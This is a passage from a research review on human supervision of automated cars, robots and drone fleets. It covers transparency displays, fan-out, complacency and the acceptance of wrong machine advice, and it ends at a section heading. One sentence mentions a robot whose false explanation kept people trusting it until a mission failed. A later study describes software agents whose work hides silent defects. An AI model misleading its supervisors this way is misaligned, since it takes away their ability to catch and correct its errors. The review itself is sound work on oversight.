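Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2020) tested the effect of explaining a partially automated car's limits to drivers in *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*. Ninety-six people who had never used driving automation each completed 12 trials in a simulator. Nine of the trials included a situation the car could not handle, such as heavy fog, missing lane markings or a lane closed by fallen objects. The car sounded an alert in some of these situations, but not when a lane was closed, so drivers had to notice the closure themselves.

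The researchers told half the participants explicitly that the car might fail to alert them, and only implied it to the other half. They also described the system's limits to each participant in one of two ways. A functional description named something the system could not do, such as recognise static objects on the road. A "scenic" description named what the driver would see, such as a motorway lane closed because of objects on the road. Each of the four combinations had 24 participants.

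Drivers intervened safely 95% of the time after the scenic description, with an average reaction time of 2.0 seconds, and 88% of the time after the functional one, with an average of 2.3 seconds. The functional description covered more situations in principle, because a car that cannot recognise static objects will also miss a stopped car or the pylons around roadworks. But the instructions did not mention these examples, so drivers had to work them out for themselves, and a concrete scene was probably easier to recognise in time. Drivers who received the functional description with the explicit warning tended to rely too much on the car, judging by their glances and interviews.

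Five of the eight situation types included an alert, so these averages appear to combine requested and driver-chosen takeovers. They also show only whether people intervened well when they needed to. Someone who has heard about fallen objects may start braking for plastic bags, and such unnecessary braking could be measured in the three uneventful trials.

Körber and colleagues (2018) had forty people experience three requested takeovers in a simulated car with conditional automation, and gave half of them the reason after each request. Those people felt they understood the system better, but the explanations did not raise their trust or acceptance. After a takeover caused by roadworks, their trust fell, while the trust of people without explanations did not change. That fall may have been appropriate, since they had just learned that the car could not handle roadworks. The experiment measured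 only trust, acceptance and perceived understanding, so it doesn't show whether these drivers would have watched the car more closely at the next roadworks or taken over before a request.

Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a display that explains why a Level 3 car is prompting the driver to intervene, which is also meant to teach drivers the car's limits.

### Telling drivers that the car has a good reason

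In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) suggest that the explanations in the 2018 experiment came too late to raise trust. They tested timing with 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car, which needed no supervision. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three surprises in each. The car explained itself seven seconds before acting, explained itself within a second after acting, said nothing, or explained its plan and asked for permission. A typical message was "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."

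These messages were explanations of competence, because they presented the car's surprising actions as reasonable. People trusted the car more when the explanation came before the action than when it came afterwards (p = 0.018) or not at all (p = 0.013). When the researchers averaged the two timings, trust was not significantly higher with explanations than without them (p = 0.48). However, the published list of events shows that the surprises differed between conditions. They included an oversized vehicle and an approaching police car when the car explained itself in advance, and a truck that had stopped abruptly when it explained itself afterwards, so some of the difference in trust may have come from the events.

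Workload did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.09). The average NASA-TLX score was only 3.5 out of 20, so an explanation could not have reduced it much. Explanations might help drivers more under partial automation, where they have to keep watching the road. Nobody took over during the experiment because the researchers had told participants not to. The higher trust therefore doesn't show whether participants would have left the car in control if they had been allowed to take over.

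*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), an earlier simulator experiment, compared messages that drivers heard before the car braked automatically. According to Du and colleagues, drivers felt most positive when the message gave only the reason for braking, but they drove most safely when it gave both the reason and the action, and least safely when it gave only the action. The experiment did not measure whether people took over needlessly, so Bogg and Birrell's finding that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions is more direct evidence on that question.

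### Showing the car's view of the road

A display can serve both aims if drivers compare it with the road. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this under partial automation with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver faced six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The car gave no warning, so every takeover was the driver's own decision.

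One group had no display. For a second group, the simulator drew boxes on the forward view around the objects the car had detected. A third group saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a fourth saw both the boxes and the path. When the car failed to detect a pedestrian, the box was missing or the planned path ran through the person.

Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events (85%) in the paper's summary. The type of display had no significant direct effect on success (p = 0.2). The table separates each display's estimated effect on success through improved situation awareness from its estimated effect in other ways. Positive numbers mean more successful takeovers than without a display, and the last column adds the two estimates.

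| Display | Change in trust | Effect through awareness | Other effects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | Not significant | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.44 |
| Planned path | +15.5 points | +0.33 | −0.34 | About 0 |
| Both | +20.8 points | +0.21 | −0.02 | +0.19 |

Only the effects through awareness were significant. Wang, He and colleagues conclude that the displays helped drivers take over by making them more aware of the situation. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had reacted in time. A driver who has just failed to brake for a pedestrian will probably give a lower rating, so the link between awareness and success may partly reflect the effect of the outcome on the ratings.

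The rise in trust is worrying because every driver's car failed six times, yet those who could see its planned path trusted it more than those who could not. With only 12 drivers per display, the estimate of −0.34 is too uncertain to show that this trust made them slower to step in. But the higher trust does show how a display meant to expose a car's mistakes can make the car seem more competent.

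The simulator also classified any takeover outside the six events as an error. Those errors would have shown whether the displays reduced needless takeovers, but the analysis covers only success and timing. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) also focuses on needed takeovers. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a collision with a motorcycle without warning, and participants were told to intervene when it behaved unsafely. People who meet a failure on every drive may also become more watchful than ordinary drivers.

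Drivers' awareness was lower when the display showed both kinds of information than when it showed only the detected objects. Wang, He and colleagues suspect that the fuller display overloaded drivers, but they did not ask about workload. They also recorded brain activity, and the type of display affected a rhythm at the front of the brain that researchers associate with mental control. However, no two displays differed significantly on that measure, so it can't be used to tell which was more demanding.

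### When drivers override a car's advice

A car can also state how reliable it is and leave the decision to the driver. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, built a model of when people should follow such a car. They first asked 315 people to rate the outcomes of several driving decisions from −10 to 10. In one case, the car approaches a junction where another vehicle may be coming, and the driver can wait for it or carry on. These were the average ratings:

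| Driver's choice | Car rightly advises avoiding | Car rightly advises carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Carry on | −3.96 | 2.77 |

The model weights these ratings by p, the chance that the car's advice is right. If the car advises carrying on, the two choices are worth

follow = 2.77 × p − 3.96 × (1 − p)

override = 0.25 × p + 5.57 × (1 − p).

If the car says the road is clear, following its advice is the better choice only if p, the chance that the car is right, is above 79%. If it advises avoiding a collision, following is better whenever p is above 21%, because needless caution does so little harm. A driver who wants to make the best choice should therefore override a car that is right 60% of the time when it says the road is clear, but follow the same car when it says to wait.

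In the next experiment, 54 people were told that the car was right 60%, 90% or 99% of the time, then received its advice on collisions, overtaking or routes. They followed the advice more often when the stated accuracy was higher, and the difference between 60% and 90% was significant (p < 0.001). They had as much time as they wanted, and their choices were worth about 15% less on average than the best possible ones. Another 54 people, who had to decide under time pressure, tended to avoid a possible collision whatever the car advised, so information about its reliability may be of little use to a driver in a hurry.

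Telling people how accurate the car is can encourage them to leave it alone if the figure is high, or to override it if the figure is low. In these experiments, however, the car prompted every decision, and participants answered by pressing a key and never saw the outcome. The results show how people weigh advice when a car asks them to choose, but a driver who is watching the road and feels uneasy may behave differently.

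### When drivers understand the car and take over anyway

Drivers sometimes take over because they want a different speed, not because they doubt the car. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's 2024 study, in which people drove on real roads with an assistant that controls a car's speed but not its steering (Level 1). The reason drivers recorded most often for intervening was that they wanted a different speed when no other traffic was involved, for example in a curve or where the speed limit changed. One driver pressed the accelerator four times as the car slowed for two lower limits, and said afterwards that the car should have slowed later and more smoothly. An explanation would not have helped, because this driver could see the signs.

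The group then built a version that learns from such corrections. Forty-three people drove the same 4.5-kilometre simulated road several times, first with the ordinary assistant and then with the learning one. The share of driving time that involved an intervention fell from 54.7% to 23.0%. Part of this fall comes from how the researchers counted. With the ordinary assistant, they counted all the time a speed adjustment remained in force, but with the learning one they counted only new adjustments, since the car had remembered the old ones. The share of time on the pedals, a fairer comparison, fell from 22.3% to 12.0%. Everyone used the learning assistant second, so practice may also have contributed.

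These drivers intervened less even though the car had become harder to understand. Its display could show a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of what it had learned earlier. Drivers complained most often about the lack of information, and several rated the ordinary assistant higher overall for that reason, although they preferred the speeds the learning assistant chose. Some also found it irritating to correct a speed the car had learned from an accidental press of the pedal. Drivers suggested an icon or a short text to explain the car's choice of speed. The researchers did not test one, and they measured satisfaction rather than workload, so it is unknown whether such an explanation would save drivers effort or further reduce interventions.

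## Do fewer interventions let one person supervise more robots?

Companies that run drones or warehouse robots would like one person to supervise many machines. If each robot needs fewer interventions, that person should be able to supervise more robots, unless watching them uses up the time saved.

### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle fan-out. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. If the person deals with one robot after another and returns to each just as its neglect time runs out, then

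fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

With a neglect time of nine minutes and an interaction time of one minute, one person can handle ten robots. Each robot takes up 10% of the person's attention. Olsen and Goodrich call this share robot attention demand in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

The formula assumes that the robots work independently and need help one at a time. It wouldn't suit two robots carrying the same box, because the person couldn't neglect one while helping the other.

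Transparency could increase fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interactions. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide an interaction into choosing which robot needs attention, working out what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. A display of each robot's goal and progress could speed up the first two steps, and an explanation of what went wrong could speed up the third. This invented example shows how much such changes could matter:

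| Effect of the display | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 120 s | 30 s | 5 |
| Person leaves the robot alone for longer | 180 s | 30 s | 7 |
| Person recovers the context faster | 120 s | 20 s | 7 |
| Both | 180 s | 20 s | 10 |
| Person leaves it alone for longer but has more to read | 180 s | 40 s | 5.5 |

A display that improves supervision may still reduce fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. Making fewer unneeded interventions increases neglect time, which is how long a robot can be left alone, but if the display also leads people to make more of the interventions that are needed, neglect time gets shorter.

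### What happened when people had 18 robots

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time (how long a robot can work alone) without a user. They gave simulated robots random goals and timed how long each one kept making progress. The results were too high, because real users stepped in earlier. Users redirected robots heading for dead ends, and gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them to get round obstacles. Neglect time therefore depends partly on what users expect the robot to do.

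The researchers then measured how long robots stayed active after each command. In a series of races for prize money, groups of eight people used 18 simulated robots to search mazes for targets. Fan-out was the average number of robots moving at once.

| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
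| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way round nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

On the smaller screen, people had to scroll to see the whole maze. The planning robots stayed active after each command for about as long as they did on the large screen, but each interaction took longer, so people kept fewer robots moving. This suggests that seeing every robot at a glance is valuable, though scrolling also slowed people's commands.

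In another race, the researchers varied the robots' speed. At their slowest speed, the bouncing robots stayed active more than three times as long after each command as at their fastest, but fan-out rose only 2.7-fold. Olsen and Wood attribute the difference to the extra time people spent choosing between robots and reorienting themselves. If robots can work alone for twice as long, one person may therefore be able to handle more of them, but not twice as many.

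### An estimate for ten robots

Modern robots can work alone for much longer. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, trained a robot arm that practised a difficult task, then undid it to set up the next attempt. If the arm failed to reset the scene, it stopped and a person put things back. On a task called Mouse, the robot worked for 1,909 seconds and needed 45 seconds of help, so it occupied 45 / 1,909 = 2.4% of a person's time. For ten such robots,

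share of the person's time = 10 × 45 / 1,909 = 24%.

The same calculation gives between 8.5% and 31% for the other three tasks. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly when people were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, one person could supervise 29 robots doing the Mouse task.

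Qiao and colleagues measured only one robot at a time and present the ten-robot figures as estimates. They point out that an average doesn't show how often several robots would need help at once, or how long they would wait. If failures were independent, then when one robot stopped, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one of the other nine already needed help. The researchers suggest staggering the robots' work and queuing their requests, but they haven't tested this.

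The estimate also leaves out monitoring. If the person looked at each of the ten robots for one second every 30 seconds, monitoring would take up 33% of their time, more than the interventions. A reliable alarm could make most of these checks unnecessary.

Even the time spent on interventions may be underestimated. On the Disk task, 20% of resets failed, which would be about 12 failures over the 60 practice attempts. The total recovery time was 21 seconds, or less than two seconds per failure. That can hardly include the time needed to notice that a robot has stopped, walk over and see what is wrong.

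People stepped in here only after a reset had failed, so there were no unneeded interventions for transparency to prevent. For people to intervene less often without leaving the robot idle, the robot would need to be more reliable.

### Problems that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell studied the delays that the simple formula leaves out. A robot may have to wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. With this waiting time (WT) included,

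fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

In the invented example above, an average wait of 30 seconds would reduce fan-out from 5 to 3.

The researchers had 12 people supervise four simulated military aircraft through two half-hour missions. The aircraft flew themselves, but people had to change the aircraft's plans when something unexpected happened. Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds while people worked on a solution. When the researchers included these delays, the predicted number of aircraft one person could handle fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display.

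The fall was smallest in a version where the aircraft armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. People had less to do, but they still overlooked problems, so having fewer required actions did not free them from monitoring.

Another version warned people about busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving it that they neglected the aircraft. In the busier mission, aircraft spent significantly longer in queues with this version than with the automatic one (p = 0.009). Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence, but it shows how information about future problems can distract people from present ones.

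Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long people took to regain context after switching aircraft, because their software recorded when someone selected an aircraft but not when that person understood its situation. How much of this time a status display could save is therefore unknown.

### From five drones to fifteen

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced pilots supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. A mixed-reality headset showed the pilots a three-dimensional model of the site with the drones, their routes and the areas already scanned. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times to test the pilots' situation awareness.

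| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0–1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (1–10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Before the main experiment, Xu and colleagues estimated a fan-out of 10.6. They calculated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average. They call the fan-out estimate an upper limit because real drones would probably need more help. With ten drones, a pilot would be busy 94% of the time. To stay below 70%, a pilot could supervise no more than seven. This fits the pilots' own views, since most of the professionals considered five realistic for actual flights.

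Output per drone may have dropped because the drones were running out of work, a problem that Olsen and Wood call task saturation. Fifteen drones inspected about 480 of the site's 532 points in total. The pilots' lower awareness of the drones' status is better evidence of overload than the drop in output, although six people are too few for a precise estimate.

Pilots intervened more with five drones, often to improve the routes. With 15, they relied more on the automation and mostly responded to alerts. One pilot said it was better to "just let it go; it will be easier that way". A large fleet can reduce interventions because pilots don't have time to make them, so a low number of interventions per drone does not show that a pilot could safely supervise more drones.

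All the pilots used the same interface, so the experiment could not test whether transparency raised the limit. Several pilots wanted to plan routes before take-off, and one said that they would know where to direct their attention if they knew where the drones would go first.

### Does transparency offset the load of extra robots?

*The impacts of multi-agent quantity, type and transparency on mental workload* (2023) comes closer to answering that question. It reports two experiments in which people worked with an assistant that assigned uncrewed vehicles and a system that held ships in position. In the first, adding agents raised workload and reduced situation awareness. In the second, greater transparency lowered workload and improved both situation awareness and performance.

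The second experiment varied transparency and the type of agent but not the number of agents, so it doesn't show whether someone supervising ten transparent robots would have as much spare capacity as someone supervising five opaque ones. The researchers recommend that designers who can improve only one thing consider the number of agents first.

The number of robots can also change during a mission, as some break down and others join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

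Compared with when the number of drones had not changed, people tended to rate their workload the same or lower after a small increase and the same or higher after a small decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that the effort of following a larger group lingers after the group shrinks. People may also have kept each rating close to their previous one, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers do not report significance tests for these differences.

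When the number of robots changed by eight or more, the differences in workload ratings disappeared. But people were less accurate after large increases and more accurate after large decreases. A supervisor who suddenly receives eight more robots may therefore miss more problems without reporting a higher workload.

### One decision for a whole swarm

Robots in a swarm coordinate with one another, so a person can direct them as a group. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), people in virtual reality used a robot sheepdog to herd 25 simulated animals. Participants performed better and reported less workload when they gave the robot commands such as "drive" than when they steered it with a joystick. This suggests that commands for a group can keep a person's work from growing with every member, though it doesn't imply a fan-out of 25, because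 each person controlled only one robot. Two of the FleetScape pilots also asked for a way to control drones in groups.

When people make one decision for many robots, a mistake can affect all of them. In 2020, Hussein and colleagues studied how 32 people decided whether to accept a simulated drone swarm's recommendations. They distinguished trust based on the swarm's reliability from trust based on its transparency. Both kinds of trust were associated with greater reliance on the swarm and faster responses, which could leave time to supervise more robots.

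People whose trust rested on reliability rejected fewer of the swarm's wrong recommendations, while people whose trust rested on transparency rejected more of them. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) reported in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* that reliability increased reliance more than transparency did, but transparency improved people's performance. A good record may therefore let someone supervise more robots but miss more errors, as can happen with a single robot. Transparency could save time without causing people to miss more errors, as long as reading the information doesn't take too long.

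Eloy and colleagues' own experiment suggests that reading an agent's explanations need not be demanding. Thirty-eight students worked in pairs with a software agent to decide where to place crime-prevention resources on a map. The agent's explanations affected the students' trust but not their mental demand. However, each pair worked with only one agent, and a person supervising ten would have ten sets of explanations to read.

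### Do experts need the same information as novices?

Fan-out also depends on the supervisor. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, published in January 2026, compared 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five experts. Each supervised one simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems, and could intervene once per mission by marking a place for it to go. Novices tended to intervene early. If they supervised several robots, this would shorten each robot's neglect time, so they could handle fewer robots.

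Stepping in early did not clearly help. The researchers continued each simulation to see how much more of the tunnels the robot would explore. The robot did not cover significantly more ground after a novice's intervention than it would have alone (p = 0.13), but it covered more after interventions by the other two groups. Novices still rated their confidence at an average of 7.0 out of 10, close to the experts' 6.8 and above the intermediate group's 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave these ratings.

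The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The analysis appears to treat each person's four missions as coming from four different people. The paper also reports group differences in area covered with p < 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with the p = 0.036 from its overall test of the same groups. The findings about experts are tentative because the study had only five.

The reasons people gave suggest that novices and experts may need different information. Novices reacted to visible signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced people gave the robot time because they knew it sometimes freed itself. A message such as "Trying another route. Will ask for help in 20 seconds" might lead a novice to wait too, but an expert would learn little from it.

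Every participant saw the robot's planned path, but that wasn't always enough for them to catch its mistakes. In one mission, the robot headed back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of taking a short unexplored one, and only a few participants noticed and corrected it. Marking the path as a repeat might have helped people at every level of experience, but the researchers didn't vary the display, so they couldn't test this.

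Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help. This preference was stronger among novices, but not significantly so. Requests for help would let a supervisor ignore robots that are working well, which a high fan-out requires. But a robot can ask only about problems its software detects. The robot that went back into the explored tunnel was still moving and following its plan, so it might never have asked for help.

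## When do fewer interventions mean worse oversight?

A supervisor may leave a robot alone because it is working well or because they have stopped checking, and the number of interventions alone may not show which is happening.

| Supervisor | Errors corrected | Errors missed | Correct actions interrupted | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 9 | 1 | 50 | 59 |
| Inattentive | 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

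The inattentive supervisor intervenes 78% less often, mostly by making 40 fewer needless stops, but misses seven errors instead of one. Oversight is therefore worse if a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless stop. A missed error probably does less harm than that when a robot packs socks, but it certainly does more when a robot hands out medicines.

### Why a good record makes people look away

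Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as a machine becomes more reliable. If so, people supervising a robot that rarely needs help may respond poorly when it does need it.

Fewer interventions can mean worse oversight when people become complacent and check a machine less because it usually works. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research in which people became worse at detecting a signal as it became rarer and as they spent longer watching for it. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explains complacency as people giving less attention to whatever they have automated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that the same review found complacency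 in experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do little to prevent it.

Checking a reliable machine less often can still be sensible. In the earlier sampling calculation, if errors become 100 times rarer, the best interval between looks becomes ten times longer. If the best interval was 30 seconds, it is now five minutes, and the supervisor will notice an error after two and a half minutes on average instead of 15 seconds. Even a perfectly rational supervisor therefore responds more slowly to each error as a robot improves, so complacency means checking less often than the best interval requires.

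The supervisor also has to know what to do. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the hardest part, while giving them less practice at it. Someone who frees a jammed robot arm by joystick only twice a year will probably be slow and clumsy at it, even if they notice the jam quickly.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that a visible failure restores attention only briefly. People oversaw software agents whose code sometimes contained silent defects, meaning faults in work that appeared successful. They caught these defects more often immediately after a visible failure, but the advantage shrank if the agent did something correctly between the failure and the defect. One participant who learned of a failed task suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked the next round more carefully. People also checked less when the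 stakes were low, time was short or the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently.

Complacency is a greater risk when a robot's errors are hard to notice. People are likely to notice if a robot arm drops a glass, but they may not notice if it puts the wrong part in the right place, because its movements look the same as usual.

Wang and colleagues found that people missed a smaller share of the better robot arm's errors than of the worse one's, the opposite of what complacency would produce. But even the better arm failed in a quarter of trials, and participants had nothing else to do. They also believed that the arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. The experiment doesn't show how they would have treated an arm that failed once a week.

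### What happened when the automation failed

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps while the automation works but does more harm when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more at any stage of a task, or if it chooses and carries out actions as well as gathering and analysing information.

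The main evidence is the group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by each outcome, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

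| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit during normal operation is well supported (p < 0.001). The harm after a failure (p = 0.03) and the loss of situation awareness (p = 0.049) are less certain because the researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. Neither result would be significant on the more common two-sided test. The reduction in workload narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test.

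Performance after a failure suffered most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, with a correlation of −0.90 across that boundary. The researchers conclude that people who may have to take over should keep some part in decisions. However, the published results suggest that only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a failure, so the correlation is much less reliable than it looks.

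Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the idea with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They found no support for it, and by their measure, situation awareness improved with more automation.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested a failure of the plant, not of the automation. A valve failed to close, while the automated assistant that guided operators through their procedures kept working. A working assistant should help people deal with a broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and it had only eight crews in each condition. Its measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew their current values. The operators themselves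 reported feeling more out of touch when the degree of automation was higher.

The objection about the valve is convincing, but it leaves the question open for experienced operators, as Wickens and colleagues acknowledge. The meta-analysis also compared machines that did more with machines that did less. A robot that does more needs fewer actions from its supervisor, so the results support the case against counting interventions. They don't show that making the same robot more predictable or transparent would have the same effect.

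### Reasons that expose bad advice

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments, each with 60 people, that varied how much a software agent disclosed and measured how often people accepted its mistakes. Both used the convoy task with fog warnings mentioned earlier. The agent, RoboLeader, suggested detours for three vehicles. It made six suggestions in each of three half-hour missions, and two of the six were wrong. Participants also had to watch camera views for threats and answer messages from their commander. Some of those messages showed that a hazard had cleared, in which case the convoy should have stayed on its route.

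One group of 20 received only the suggestion, another was also told the reason, and a third was also told the reason and how old the information behind it was. In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, and the longer messages explained how RoboLeader had weighed each hazard.

| Average per person | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
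| Experiment 1: wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Experiment 1: correct advice rejected (out of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 2: wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Experiment 2: correct advice rejected (out of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, showing the reason reduced acceptance of wrong advice by about two-thirds (p = 0.001), but also showing the age of that information reversed most of the reduction (p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues attribute the reversal to the ambiguity of the age, since a four-hour-old report of fog might no longer be true.

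If rejecting a suggestion counts as an intervention, the three groups in the first experiment intervened about 3.6, 6.0 and 4.1 times. Someone who made no mistakes would have intervened six times. A designer trying to minimize interventions would have chosen to show only the suggestion, which led to the worst decisions.

Trust ratings would have been an equally misleading measure of oversight. The group that caught the most wrong advice gave the lowest average trust rating, 54.4 out of 84, compared with 58.6 for the group without reasons and 61.6 for the group that saw the reason and its age. Only the difference between the two groups with reasons was significant (p = 0.029). Overall workload scores (NASA-TLX) did not differ significantly between the three groups.

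Wright and colleagues interpret accepting wrong advice as complacency, but it could also have been a sensible choice. They had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so someone who didn't know why RoboLeader recommended a detour had little reason to reject it. Participants who knew the reason was fog could compare it with the commander's message that the fog had lifted. Knowing the reason may therefore have helped them reject wrong advice without making them more attentive.

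In the second experiment, giving reasons did not significantly change how much wrong advice people accepted. Even without reasons, people accepted much less wrong advice than in the first experiment, but they also rejected over four times as much correct advice. For the groups without reasons, d′ (a measure of how well people tell good advice from bad), roughly estimated from the averages, was 1.4 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. Seeing hazards on both routes seems to have made people more willing to reject advice without improving their judgement much. In the first experiment, giving the reason raised d′ to about 2.2.

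The longer explanations in the second experiment did not seem to burden people. Average ratings of mental demand were 83.8 without reasons, 76.5 with reasons, and 72.3 with both reasons and their age. The difference between having and not having reasons narrowly missed statistical significance. People's pupils were also smaller when they received reasons (p = 0.045), which may mean they were working less hard.

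### Convincing explanations that are wrong

People could catch RoboLeader's mistakes because the commander's messages gave them independent evidence. The people who followed the four-legged robot towards the riverbed had no such evidence, and the robot's false explanation kept them trusting it until the mission failed.

People sometimes discount the evidence they have. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot, and their most common explanation was that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. Many were likely to follow it even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. They trusted it too much whether it communicated with low or high transparency, so more information about the robot may not help someone who doubts their own memory.

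A detailed display can also make bad advice more persuasive. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with more transparent automation rejected its wrong advice less often and were worse at telling good advice from bad. One possible reason is that people see a full set of charts and assume the calculation behind them is sound, without examining the additional information closely enough to verify the advice.

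The same 2024 study tested whether a machine could warn people about its own likely mistakes. For 67 of the 131 participants, the adviser described itself as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which participants learned meant 90% or 60% sure. When it was less confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, took longer and reported more workload. The labels did not improve d′. People could use them to judge when to be suspicious but not to identify what was wrong, and they were more likely to accept a mistake when the adviser was highly confident.

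Legible motion could have a similar weakness, but Liu and colleagues did not specifically test confident wrong guesses.

### When transparency has improved people's judgement

Transparency can help people tell a robot's good actions from its bad ones, so they could interrupt it less often without missing more of its errors. This is the strongest argument that fewer interventions need not mean worse oversight.

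The 2024 study supports part of this reply. Each participant chose between two uncrewed vehicles in 200 missions, with an adviser that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed how the adviser had calculated its scores and which conditions it had taken into account. This information raised d′, lowered workload, and helped people make correct decisions faster.

The whole improvement in judgement came from accepting more correct advice. The share of correct actions that people interrupt, f, went down, while the share of errors that they correct, h, did not change significantly. People also became more inclined to agree with the adviser overall. Making fewer unneeded interventions is a benefit, but it doesn't solve the automation conundrum, which is about errors that people miss. Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment had a similar limit with its more reliable adviser.

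The first RoboLeader experiment and Mercado and colleagues' 2016 base-defence experiment provide evidence that transparency raises h. In the 2020 swarm study, people whose trust was based on transparency also rejected more wrong recommendations, but this is only an association.

Transparency has also helped people react sooner to a physical robot's mistakes. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to tell a two-armed robot which object to put on which plate, and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. The robot's screen showed a pair of eyes that looked at whatever the robot was attending to. In one condition, the pupils also showed an image of that object or place, like a reflection. People weren't told what the eyes were for, but when the robot went for the wrong object, they stopped it after 4.66 seconds on average with the images and 5.52 seconds without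 them.

Wang and colleagues did not find this earlier detection with legible motion. The images may have been easier to interpret than a curved path because they showed the chosen object directly. But participants spent only about five minutes with each version, and the robot made a mistake in two of every three trials. Participants expected errors and had no other job to distract them.

Errors were also common in the other experiments that support the reply. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and the vehicle adviser a quarter of the time. Participants also had time to think, because the RoboLeader simulation paused while they decided and the vehicle experiment allowed up to 25 seconds. Participants in the vehicle experiment also learned after each mission whether the adviser had been right. A supervisor who has watched a warehouse robot work without a fault for a month gets little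 such feedback and may have only a second to react.

### What a fair test would need

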